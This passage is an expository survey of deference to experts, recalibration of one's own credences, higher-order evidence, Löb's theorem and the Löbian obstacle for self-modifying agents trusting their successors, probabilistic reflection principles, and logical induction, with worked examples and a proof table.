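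Extending Trust from claims to quantities, such as the payoff of a bet, solves this problem. Given that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, the agent's estimate should be at least t. She violates this here, because she knows that the expert's estimate of the payoff is at least 30 cents, while her own is negative. Dorst and colleagues call the stronger principle Total Trust and prove that it is equivalent to Value. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every measure in a broad class. Expecting the expert to have a better Brier score isn't enough, since an agent can expect this for every claim and still violate Trust.

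Their work also shows that an expert need not be calibrated to deserve deference on a particular question. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, two wet and two dry. A forecaster says 100% in one wet case, 0% in one dry case and 60% in the other two. It rains in only half the cases where she says 60%, so Reflection fails. But someone whose own credence in rain is 50% should still let her decide whether to buy a 59-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Without the forecaster, that person would decline the ticket and gain nothing. The forecaster would buy it in three of the cases, gaining 41 cents in each of the two wet ones and losing 59 cents in the dry one, for an average gain of about 6 cents across all four cases.

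### Objections to Trust

Trust implies that whenever it is right to be certain of something, it is also right to be certain that this certainty is right. If we should be certain of exactly what we are in a position to know, then anyone in a position to know something is also in a position to know that she knows it. Many philosophers reject this, largely because of Timothy Williamson's arguments about the limits of discrimination, which include the clock case. Dorst accepts the implication. In his 2016 draft, he redescribes the clock case so that a person first settles on a best guess and may then be unsure how large her margin of error is. The position of the hand then no longer determines what she should believe. Someone who finds the original description more natural has a reason to reject Trust.

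Another objection, from Nilanjan Das and Williamson, involves two paintings, each of which may be real or fake. A person looking at a real painting can tell that it is real, but can't tell that a fake is fake. If the four combinations are equally likely beforehand, the right credence that both are real is 1 if both are, ½ if just one is, and ¼ if neither is. Someone looking at two fakes can't rule out any of the four combinations. If she supposes that the right credence is at least ½, three equally likely combinations remain, and both paintings are real in only one of them. Her credence that both are real, on that supposition, should therefore be 1/3, which violates Trust.

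Dorst replies that this model implies inconsistent things about which painting she would be surer of if both were real. He divides the possibility that both are real into three cases, according to whether her evidence is firmer for one painting, for the other, or for neither. But then a person who sees one real painting and one fake must be able to rule out that both are real and equally easy to recognise, and it isn't obvious how she could.

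Williamson and Das have also shown that agents who are unsure of the right credences can lose money on bets priced at those credences. In the two-world example, suppose an agent in world 2 agrees to buy a ticket that pays $1 in world 1, priced at the right credence for world 1, whatever that is. She thinks there is a 40% chance she will pay 90 cents and win, and a 60% chance she will pay 40 cents and lose, so she expects to lose 20 cents. Dorst and colleagues answer that the bet is not a single option, because its price depends on the world. If she saw the price before agreeing, she would know which world she was in. They doubt that such losses show irrationality, but say the question needs more discussion.

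Trust, even if correct, concerns the credences that the evidence supports, which may differ from the ones the agent forms. Dorst's case for the value of evidence explicitly leaves out the risk that the agent will misread it. A tired doctor can accept that the right credence in her diagnosis is a good guide to the truth and still doubt that her own credence is the right one. Her track record is part of her evidence about whether it is.

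## Can an agent coherently correct for its own unreliability?

Suppose a forecaster looks back over 200 claims that she held at 80% and finds that only 120 were true. She is about to give 80% to another claim of the same kind. Recalibration means replacing a stated probability with the frequency of truth observed at that stated probability, which here is 60%. A more cautious forecaster would also give some weight to her earlier opinion of herself. If she began by expecting a rate of 80%, and that expectation was worth ten observations, she can reason as if she had already seen eight true claims and two false ones. Her estimate of the rate is then

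(8 + 120)/(10 + 200) ≈ 61%.

Moving from 80% to 61% looks like ordinary learning from experience, but Dawid argued that it can be incoherent.

### Dawid's objection

Recalibration seems to give the same claim two probabilities. The natural explanation is that she held the 80% before she saw her record and the 61% afterwards. This works if she wrote down all 201 figures in advance and then checked the first 200 claims. She was unsure how often such claims are true, and conditionalising on the results lowers her probability for the last claim from 80% to 61%.

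Dawid's objection concerns a forecaster who learns the result of each forecast. When she says 80% for the 201st claim, her evidence already includes the first 200 results. If 80% is her coherent credence given all that evidence, she can't learn from the same results a second time.

If all the claims looked equally well supported and she had the prior worth ten observations, she would have started at 80% and revised her forecast after each claim. One true claim would have raised her next forecast to 9/11, or 82%, and one false claim would have lowered it to 8/11, or 73%. After 100 claims, 60 of them true, she would have been saying 62%. Saying 80% every time was inconsistent with that prior, because she was treating the claims as independent, as if she could learn nothing about one from another. On that view, the probability that 120 or fewer of the 200 would be true was less than one in a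 billion, yet even after such a result she would have to give the next claim 80%.

She could put the record down to bad luck, though luck is a poor explanation for a record this bad. *The calibration question* proposes that a person who regards probabilities as degrees of belief may appeal to luck, but must balance her sense of luck against a sense of how inadequate her knowledge is.

Dawid also warned that recalibrated forecasts might pass only the test that prompted the recalibration. Suppose 100 of the 200 claims were about history, and she got 90 of them right, while the other 100 were about geography, and she got 30 right. If she changes every 80% to 60%, her confidence will match her overall accuracy, but her estimates will be 30 points too low for history and 30 points too high for geography.

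He still thought that a forecaster with a record like this should modify or replace her probabilities, as she would a failing diagnostic program, even if that meant giving up coherence.

### Kadane's comment

In his published comment, Kadane accepted Dawid's theorem and criticised only the lesson Dawid drew from it. He held that if the forecaster's complete prior still yields 80% after 120 of 200 claims have proved true, that record gives her no reason to stop saying 80%.

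But he also thought that no human could state such a prior. Even if she considered only whether each day was wet or dry, a prior for 30 days would have to settle more than a billion forecasts, one for each day given every possible record of the days before it.

This second point weakens the objection to recalibration. Nobody has worked out a complete prior, so when a real forecaster says 80%, the figure may not reflect everything she knows about her record. If it doesn't, she can adjust for what it leaves out without counting any evidence twice.

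### Why one correction cannot fit every claim

A rule that changes every 80% to 61% has another problem, which does not depend on feedback. Suppose a detective thinks exactly one of five suspects is guilty and considers each equally likely. Her credence that the culprit is among the first four is 80%. If she corrects this to 61%, she must give the fifth suspect 39%. The same reasoning applies to any four of the suspects, so the rule gives each of the five 39%, for a total of 195% instead of 100%.

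Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove the general result that a correction which depends only on the stated probability can't change anything if the figures are coherent both before and after it. Let f(p) be the corrected figure for a stated probability p. If n exclusive possibilities are equally likely and one must be true, each has probability 1/n. The corrected figures must also sum to 1, so f(1/n) = 1/n. A claim that covers k of the possibilities has probability k/n, and its corrected figure must be k × f(1/n) = k/n. The proof needs enough equally likely possibilities, but anyone who has a smooth distribution for some quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, can divide its range into as many equally likely intervals as she likes.

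A correction can avoid this result if it depends on what the claim is about. A forecaster who predicts rain too often can lower her 80% for rain to 70% and raise her 20% for no rain to 30%, but she can't make the same change to every claim she holds at 80%.

It can also escape if the original figures were never coherent probabilities. Kadane and Fischhoff think this is often true of the numbers people give in experiments, which depend on details such as the response scale. They warn against simple corrections even then. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions, where they get perhaps 60% right, and underconfident on easy ones, where they get perhaps 80% right. One plausible explanation is that people expect middling difficulty and adjust too little. A correction learned from hard questions would then make their figures for easy ones worse. Kadane and Fischhoff would rather give people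 prompt, clear feedback, so that their figures need no correction.

### Roush's equation

A coherent person has trouble even expressing doubt about a belief she still holds. Suppose she is more than 99% sure of a claim and knows that she is. She cannot also be 5% sure that she is wrong, because then her credence in the claim would be at most 95%. Andy Egan and Adam Elga suggested that she should revise her belief and conclude only that she was unreliable before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a fault in her past self gives her no reason to change what she believes now.

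Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, avoids the difficulty by using two kinds of probability. P is the agent's credence, and PR is an objective probability, which describes how often things turn out a certain way in the world. Her reliability at credence x is the objective probability of a claim q when she believes it to degree x, written PR(q | P(q) = x). Coherence doesn't require P and PR to agree, so she can believe q to degree 80% and suspect that such beliefs are true only 60% of the time. Roush's rule for resolving the conflict is

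P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

If an agent supposes that her credence in q is x and that claims she believes to that degree have an objective probability of y, her credence in q should be y. Roush derives this from coherence and an extension of David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires one's credence in a claim to be y given that its objective chance is y. If the agent updates by conditionalisation, learning that claims she believes to degree 80% have an objective probability of 61% lowers her credence in q from 80% to 61%. The rule can also raise her credence if she learns that she has been underconfident.

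Roush's rule keeps Dawid's assumptions of coherence and conditionalisation but drops his premise that the agent's credence already reflects all her evidence, including her track record. Roush's agent first forms a credence of 80%, and only then considers what her reliability implies about it.

An agent who needs this correction every day still doesn't fit Dawid's theorem. By the second day she already has the record, so if 80% comes to mind again, it isn't her credence given everything she knows. She can restore coherence by treating that first impression as evidence, like a gauge reading, and setting her credence to the probability of the claim given the impression and her record, which is 61%. Dawid's theorem applies to the 61%, so she must expect it to be calibrated. She can therefore coherently correct her first impressions, but not her final credences.

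### The pilot short of oxygen

Evidence about one's reliability is rarely as clear as a record of 200 claims. In one of Christensen's examples, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to fly 50 miles further than she had planned. She then notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, can impair her reasoning without her noticing.

For uncertain evidence like this, Roush takes a weighted average. Let r be the pilot's credence that her first figure x is reliable, and m the probability she would give the claim if it is not. Her new credence should be

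r × x + (1 − r) × m.

Suppose half of all pilots at that altitude have hypoxia, so r is 50%. She has no idea which way she might have erred, so she sets m to 50%. If she was 99% sure she had enough fuel, her credence should fall to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 74.5%. The table gives other cases with the same m.

| First credence | Credence that it is reliable | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 99% |
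| 99% | 60% | 79.4% |
| 99% | 50% | 74.5% |
| 99% | 30% | 64.7% |
| 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | Any | 50% |

If she knew that hypoxia makes pilots too optimistic about fuel, she would choose a lower m. The result therefore depends on her judgement about what kind of mistakes she would make, and she can't learn that from the altimeter.

Roush also applies the formula to other people's opinions. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split the bill at an ordinary restaurant, and one says that they owe $500 each. The other knows that this is very unlikely whatever anyone's calculation shows, so r and m are both tiny for her friend's answer, and she has almost no reason to doubt her own.

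### Calibrationism and the steadfast view

Higher-order evidence is evidence about what one's evidence supports, or about how well one has judged that evidence. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* describes a detective who has rationally concluded that John is the murderer when someone reminds her that she hasn't slept for days. Philosophers disagree about whether she should now be less confident in her conclusion.

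Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, describes the two main answers using a pilot called Aisha. Her gauges and maps make it 99% likely that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and she correctly works this out. Then she learns that pilots at her altitude who do this kind of reasoning reach the right conclusion only half the time. Calibrationists hold that her credence should fall to 50%. Defenders of the steadfast view hold that it should stay at 99%, because the state of her brain has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. (Roush's pilot ends up at 74.5% because half the pilots in her example are unimpaired. Aisha's 50% is the success rate for all of them.)

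The steadfast view has a strong argument from accuracy. If Aisha gives 99% to a claim that the evidence makes 99% likely, her expected Brier score is 0.0099. If she gives it 50%, her score is 0.25, which is far worse. But these figures assume that she succeeds in finding out what her evidence supports. If she decides to give 99% to whatever conclusion she reaches at that altitude, she will be right only half the time, and her expected score is

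0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.99² ≈ 0.49.

Now 50% is the better choice. Schoenfield's explanation is that the usual accuracy arguments evaluate a rule by what happens if a person conforms to it, while calibrationism does better if we evaluate the rule as a plan that a person makes knowing she may fail to carry it out.

Schoenfield rejects the objection that the steadfast view demands something an impaired pilot cannot do. Aisha may be perfectly well and able to do the calculation, and calibrationists still want her to lower her confidence. Inability also does not always excuse a belief. A sports fan's predictions are irrational when hope and fear distort them, even if she knows she cannot prevent it.

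The steadfast view has its own awkward consequences. If Aisha stays confident about the fuel while accepting that her evidence may not support this, she has to think she may have reached a true belief by luck. She could even use her confidence as a reason to think that she doesn't have hypoxia. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she could do this repeatedly and build up a record of apparent successes checked only against her own opinions.

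### Does calibrationism conflict with conditionalisation?

On Sunday evening, at home, Aisha supposes that she will get Monday's readings. On that supposition, she is 99% sure that she will have enough fuel. Also supposing that she will have hypoxia on Monday makes no difference, because she doesn't have it while she is thinking about the question. Conditionalisation therefore seems to require her to be 99% sure on Monday, once she has learned both things, whereas calibrationism requires her to be 50% sure.

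Christensen suspected that the conflict arises because Aisha's knowledge of what time it is has changed, and we can make this suspicion precise. On Monday, Aisha knows that hypoxia may have spoiled the calculation she is relying on *now*. Her Monday credence should therefore match her Sunday credence on the supposition that she has the new evidence *and* that it is already Monday morning. On that supposition, she has reason to distrust her calculation, so even on Sunday this conditional credence can be 50%. If she follows it, she is updating as a Bayesian should, provided conditionalisation is extended to cover the passage of time.

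This argument still has a gap. If Aisha could fix Monday's credence on Sunday, while her head was clear, she would expect 99% to be the most accurate choice. But she can't expect to carry out that choice, because hypoxia may spoil Monday's calculation and, in this version, her memory of any calculation she did on Sunday. The options she can count on are to trust Monday's calculation, with an expected score of 0.49, or to set it aside, with a score of 0.25.

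A defender of the steadfast view can reply with the sports fan example, since what Aisha can count on doing may not determine what her evidence supports. The argument still shows that calibrationism is compatible with Bayesian updating. Whether calibrationism also gives the most accurate rule depends on whether we compare all the rules she might follow or only those she can expect to follow successfully. The second comparison seems more useful to someone deciding how to fly a plane.

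### Treating a thinker as a thermometer

We trust a thermometer only as far as we think it reliable, and according to calibrationism, people should treat their own judgements the same way. On the simplest version of this view, a person's credence in her conclusion should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself before she considered the question.

Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz object that simply matching confidence in a conclusion to expected reliability ignores how well the agent reasoned. In their example, Anton and Ana have the same evidence, which supports a claim q. Anton correctly concludes that q is true, and Ana mistakenly concludes that it is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. The rule tells Anton to be 60% sure of q and Ana to be 60% sure that q is false, so Anton gets no credit for reading the evidence correctly.

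Sliwa and Horowitz propose instead that both should be 60% sure of whatever the evidence really supports, which is q. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Ana can't follow this advice, because she thinks the evidence supports the opposite conclusion and can't tell from the 60% figure that she made a mistake.

Roush's equation gives the original reasoning a larger role than the simple rule does, because the correction depends on how confident the person was, and someone who reached 95% may have a different reliability from someone who reached 70%. But if Anton was 80% sure of q, Ana was 80% sure that q was false, and both had the same reliability at that level, the equation would correct them by the same amount. This seems right as advice, since neither can tell from the inside which of them made the mistake, though one may still have reasoned better than the other.

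### What vouches for the correction?

The correction also comes from fallible reasoning. In the opening example, the forecaster arrived at 61% by treating her prior opinion as worth ten observations. If she had treated it as worth 200, her estimate would have been (160 + 120)/400 = 70%, and if 1,000, about 77%. She could choose the weight by studying how well people's old records predict their later ones, but she would need some prior opinion to interpret that study too.

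Doubt about a correction doesn't always call for another one. If she thinks her true rate is equally likely to be 56% or 66%, she should still say 61%. The regress is a bigger problem when each new doubt shifts the credence in the same direction. Suppose the pilot, whose corrected credence is 74.5%, doubts her correction as much as she doubted her first calculation and applies the same formula again. Her credence falls to 62.3%, then to 56.1%, and approaches 50% if she continues. If each doubt is instead a tenth as strong as the one before, so that the probability she gives to having made a mistake goes from 50% to 5% to 0.5%, her credence levels off at about 73%.

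An agent who corrects for her own unreliability can doubt each correction in turn, but in practice she can stop once further doubts are too small to affect what she does. No correction is guaranteed to work, though, because corrected forecasts are still forecasts, and the adversary that Oakes (1985) described can make any forecasts he can predict miscalibrated. The best she can do is keep checking her corrected forecasts against outcomes established independently of her opinions.

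### Recalibration and discrimination

Even perfect recalibration may leave a forecaster no better at telling true claims from false ones. AUROC, the usual measure of this discrimination, depends only on how the forecaster's probabilities are ranked, so a correction that preserves the ranking doesn't change it.

Suppose the forecaster also assigned 60% probability to 200 claims, of which 90 were true. She corrects her 80% figures to 60% and her 60% figures to 45%.

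| | Calibration gaps | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 20 and 15 points | 0.275 | 0.575 |
| After correction | 0 and 0 points | 0.244 | 0.575 |

A correction that assigns the same probability to two groups of claims can change AUROC. It raises AUROC only if the forecaster had ranked the two groups in the wrong order, and the improvement then comes from discarding her ranking.

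To discriminate better, she has to use something besides her first estimate. If her 80% claims divide into history and geography as before, she can say 90% for history and 30% for geography. If those rates continue, her average Brier score on these claims will be 0.15, compared with 0.24 if she says 60% for all of them.

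## Can a reasoner trust its own proofs?

A forecaster can compare her probabilities with what happens, but a mathematician usually checks a theorem only by checking the steps of its proof. If each step follows from the axioms by the rules, she accepts the theorem, so she is relying on the axioms and rules. A fixed set of axioms and rules is called a formal system, and logicians have asked whether such a system can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

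Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic. We can give every sentence and every proof a code number, so the claim that T has a proof of some sentence φ becomes a claim about numbers, which we can write in T's own language. Call this claim □φ. For T to trust itself would be for it to prove, for every sentence φ,

□φ → φ.

In words, if φ is provable in T, then φ is true. Anyone who believes T's axioms would presumably accept all of these statements, so it is surprising that T can prove so few of them.

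### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as the result that no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency. The theorem assumes that the theory is consistent, since an inconsistent one can prove anything. This rules out complete self-trust. If such a theory T could prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 (if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1), it could combine this with its proof that 0 ≠ 1 to prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, which would amount to proving its own consistency.

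Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, covers every other sentence too:

**If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.**

Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. T can prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable, then it is true" only if T can prove the conjecture itself.

The proof uses three facts about provability.

- **Rule 1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A. A computer can check any proof, and T can reproduce the check.
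- **Rule 2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If A → B and A both have proofs, joining them gives a proof of B.
- **Rule 3.** T proves □A → □□A. This is Rule 1, established inside T.

It also uses a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves. Let L be the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ", so that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

| Step | T proves | Reason |
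|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | How we built L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Rule 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Rule 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Rule 2 again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Rule 3 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | Steps 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Step 8 is equivalent to L |
| 10 | □L | Rule 1 |
| 11 | φ | Steps 8 and 10 |

The first six steps show that a proof of L would lead to a proof of φ. By assumption, a proof of φ implies φ, so T has shown that if L is provable, then φ. That statement is L, so T has proved L, and φ follows.

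If T proved □φ → φ for every sentence φ, it would therefore prove every sentence, including false ones. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) concludes that a system can establish its own reliability only for statements it can already prove. A coherent forecaster, by contrast, must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, whether or not that certainty is justified.

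### Handing over to a copy

Working mathematicians rarely notice the restriction, because once they have a proof of φ, they can assert φ without first proving that provable sentences are true. The restriction matters to a reasoner that has to rely on proofs it has not seen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described such a case in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action serves its goal. Suppose the agent controls the gate of a reservoir, and let S(b) be the claim that setting b keeps the water below the top of the dam. The agent will choose a setting b only after finding a proof of S(b) in T. It can now hand control to a copy of itself on a faster computer. The copy follows the same rule and also uses T.

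Handing over is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that it is safe. It might reason like this:

1. The copy will choose a setting b only if T proves S(b). The agent can confirm this by reading the copy's code.
2. If T proves S(b), then S(b) is true.
3. So whatever setting the copy chooses will be safe.

The second step is □S(b) → S(b), and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it only for settings it can already prove safe. Suppose closing the gate completely would make the dam overflow. If T proved the second step for that setting, T would also prove that closing the gate is safe, and the agent might close it.

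The agent cannot approve the copy merely because the copy acts only on proofs. It could instead work out every setting the copy might choose and prove each one safe, but then it would have done the copy's work in advance, and there would be little point in handing over to a faster machine. The same difficulty arises if the agent stays in charge, because leaving its own program to run tomorrow amounts to handing over to a copy.

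This is the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the trust the agent lacks as the ability to prove that whatever its successors conclude will be true.

### Weaker successors and other ways round

A system can prove that a weaker system is reliable. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ add to T₀, for each sentence φ, the axiom that if T₀ proves φ, then φ is true. Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because the agent can carry out the second step of the reservoir argument. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve any successor in this way.

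Each handover therefore leaves the successor able to prove less, although an agent that wants to improve itself would presumably want its successors to prove more. Starting with a stronger theory only delays the point at which the handovers must stop, and it requires stronger assumptions. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a version of this scheme for HOL, a higher-order logic system used to check proofs by computer. According to Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews*, a system must assume n nested inaccessible cardinals to survive n rounds of checking its future versions. These are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building sets from smaller ones. Mathematicians often make such assumptions, but if one of them were inconsistent, the agent could prove any action safe.

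The agent could instead trust only short proofs. For any sentence φ and any fixed length, T can prove that if φ has a proof of at most that length, then φ is true. The obvious method is to check every possible proof up to that length, but with an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 symbols, so nobody could finish the search. A version of Löb's theorem applies to reasoners with limited memory and speed too, as Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

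Another approach is to check each change as it comes. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a program makes to itself should carry a proof, which makes it possible to prove things about the whole system even though its code changes. An agent that checks each proof itself never has to trust proofs it has not seen, but the checker has to stay in place. To replace it with another checker that uses the same logic, the agent again needs to know that whatever the new checker accepts is true.

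### Probabilities in place of truth

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried giving up certainty. They started from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. A common response is to treat such sentences as neither true nor false. But as the four explain in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), this also leaves many ordinary sentences about the language undefined. They proposed giving these sentences probabilities instead.

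Let P(φ) be a reasoner's credence in φ. The reasoner's language also contains a symbol for its own credences, written P('φ') inside the language, so it can have opinions about them. Coherence is a stronger requirement here than for a weather forecaster. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* explains it in terms of models, which are complete ways for the sentences of the language to be true or false together without contradiction. The reasoner spreads probability over the models, and P(φ) is the total probability of those in which φ is true. A coherent reasoner therefore gives probability 1 to every theorem, however long its proof.

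The reflection principle of Christiano and his colleagues is that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If the reasoner's credence in φ is 0.7, the reasoner is certain that this credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It can be certain of its credence to within any margin, however narrow, but it need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7.

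The reason for the margin becomes clear when we consider a sentence G that is true if and only if its own probability is below one half:

G ↔ P('G') < ½.

If P(G) were below ½, the reasoner would be certain that P('G') is below ½. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above ½, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be exactly ½.

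If the reasoner knew that P('G') is exactly ½, it would know that P('G') is not below ½ and so be certain that G is false, which is another contradiction. Under the reflection principle, it is certain that P('G') lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it does not know whether P('G') is below ½. It gives credence ½ to P('G') being very slightly below ½, which is also its credence in G.

### The fixed point

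To prove that some coherent assignment satisfies the principle for all sentences at once, Christiano and his colleagues looked for an assignment that correctly describes itself. For example, suppose a reasoner is certain that P('G') lies within every margin of a trial value x. The reasoner must give G credence 1 if x is below ½ and credence 0 if x is above ½. If x is exactly ½, the reasoner cannot tell which side of ½ P('G') is on, so any credence from 0 to 1 is allowed. A graph of the allowed credences against x runs along 1, drops vertically at ½ and continues along 0. It crosses the diagonal, where the credence equals x, at ½. The vertical segment fills the kind of jump that let Oakes's adversary defeat every forecaster.

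The full proof does this for all sentences at once. It takes a trial assignment P′ and considers all the coherent assignments that are certain, for any given margin, that each credence lies within that margin of its value in P′. At least one such assignment always exists, since we can build a model in which the symbol for credence has exactly the values in P′. Any mixture of two qualifying assignments also qualifies, as does the limit of any convergent sequence of them. Under these conditions, Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment qualifies when it is itself the trial assignment.

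### What the reasoner cannot know

A reasoner can satisfy the reflection principle but cannot be certain that it does. Let H be a sentence equivalent to P('H') < 1. If P(H) were below 1, then by the reflection principle the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of H, which is a contradiction. Therefore P(H) = 1, and the reasoner is wrongly certain that P('H') is below 1.

Now suppose the reasoner is also certain of its own coherence and of the reflection principle, stated in its own language for all sentences. From "P('H') is below 1", it can infer that it is certain of "P('H') is below 1". Since that sentence is equivalent to H, it concludes that P('H') = 1, which contradicts its existing certainty that P('H') is below 1.

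*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that letting a reasoner doubt its own coherence does not help much, because a coherent reasoner that satisfies the principle must give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and the principle holds. The post grew out of an attempt to give this claim a small positive probability, so that the reasoner could become surer of it by conditioning, which cannot raise a probability of zero.

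The reasoner is also certain that P('H') is below 1 but above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on without end. If its probabilities are countably additive, it is certain that all these bounds hold together. No ordinary number satisfies them all, so the reasoner must believe in numbers infinitesimally close to 1. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this argument to prove that every such reasoner assigns probability zero to the claim that the ordinary whole numbers are the only whole numbers. It traces the result to countable additivity, and constructs a finitely additive assignment that uses only the ordinary numbers and satisfies a version of the principle.

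### Why there is no algorithm

Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable assignment exists, but no algorithm can compute one because, as *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out, no computable assignment can be coherent over first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". If a computer could calculate P(φ) to within 0.1, we could separate every theorem from every sentence with a disproof by checking whether the answer was above ½. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

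*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that if a probability assignment interprets arithmetical sentences as statements about the ordinary whole numbers, it cannot even be defined in the language of arithmetic. Such an assignment would give probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so defining it would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Logical inductors can be computed, but they approach coherence only in the limit.

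### Löb's theorem for probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem fails for reasoners of this kind. The obvious probabilistic version would be that a reasoner can prove Q whenever it can prove "if P('Q') is at least 0.9, then Q". This version fails when Q is 0 = 1. The reasoner can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that its credence in 0 ≠ 1 is above 0.9. If it also knows that its credences in a sentence and its negation sum to 1, it can prove that P('0 = 1') is below 0.1. It can then prove "if P('0 = 1') is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the first half is provably false, even though it can disprove 0 = 1.

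Löb's own argument fails for credences at step 5, where a proof of L guarantees a proof that L is provable. A reasoner whose credence in L is 0.9 can be certain only that this credence is above 0.9 minus some small margin. The remaining steps establish Q when P('L') is slightly above 0.9, but L also covers a credence of exactly 0.9, so they do not establish L.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* concludes that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust, but notes that a useful argument for cooperation does not carry over directly to agents that act on high probabilities. The argument concerns two agents, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. These rules imply that if their joint cooperation is provable, it will happen. By Löb's theorem, their joint cooperation is therefore provable, so they cooperate.

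Removing the obstacle also would not let the reasoner treat its confident beliefs as true. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, it gives each ticket a 99.9% chance of losing. If it could prove that everything it believes to that degree is true, it could prove that no ticket wins. At most, it can hope to establish that such beliefs are true about 99.9% of the time, which is a claim about calibration. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests a different principle, that every sentence a system can prove has probability 1. This resembles self-trust, but Gödel's theorem may not rule it out, because a sentence with probability 1 need not be true.

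Armstrong's example leaves one special case open. If a reasoner can prove that A is true whenever P('A') is above zero, A may still follow. He thought this would do little harm, because nearly every sentence the reasoner takes seriously has a credence above zero.

### The procrastination paradox

Even if a long line of agents could trust one another, they might never achieve their goal. Suppose each agent can press a button or leave it to the next, and the goal is for somebody to press it eventually. The first agent reasons that the second will leave the button alone only if it is certain that a later agent will press it. If the first agent trusts that certainty, it can conclude that leaving the button to the second is safe. Every later agent can reason the same way, so nobody presses it.

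*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds this failure in agents that consult a reflective oracle, the idealised device used in the grain-of-truth results. The oracle can consistently answer that the button eventually gets pressed while also answering, for each agent, that the agent doesn't press it. The post also mentions a proof that the logic of Christiano and his colleagues has the same problem. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest ways of restoring trust between an agent and its successors lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

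The descending chain avoids the paradox because it ends. An agent that starts with T₃ allows at most three handovers, and the agent with T₀ cannot approve a successor, so it has to press the button itself.

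## Can a reasoner with limited computing time trust its later beliefs?

Nobody knows whether the digit at position 10¹⁰⁰ in the decimal expansion of π is a 7. The answer follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but every known way of finding it would take far more steps than any computer could perform. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims like this, which proof or computation would settle given enough time. A reasoner can reduce it by calculating for longer, without observing anything new, unlike uncertainty about a coin that has landed out of sight.

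A sensible reasoner would give the claim a credence of about 10%, but that credence is incoherent. The axioms imply what the digit is, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms must have a credence of 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't. Coherence therefore requires her to know the answer already, and doesn't help her choose a credence until she has worked it out.

The betting argument for coherence sets the same impossible standard. If she will pay or accept 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who knows the digit is sure to profit from her.

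*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that a program can keep revising its probabilities so that in the limit they are coherent and agree with everything provable in arithmetic. But this is unhelpful, because the program never has any guarantee of how close its current probabilities are to the limit, or even of whether a given one is too high or too low.

### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the betting test so that a computer can pass it. A bookmaker may win some money from the reasoner, but no bookmaker with limited computing time may be able to win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

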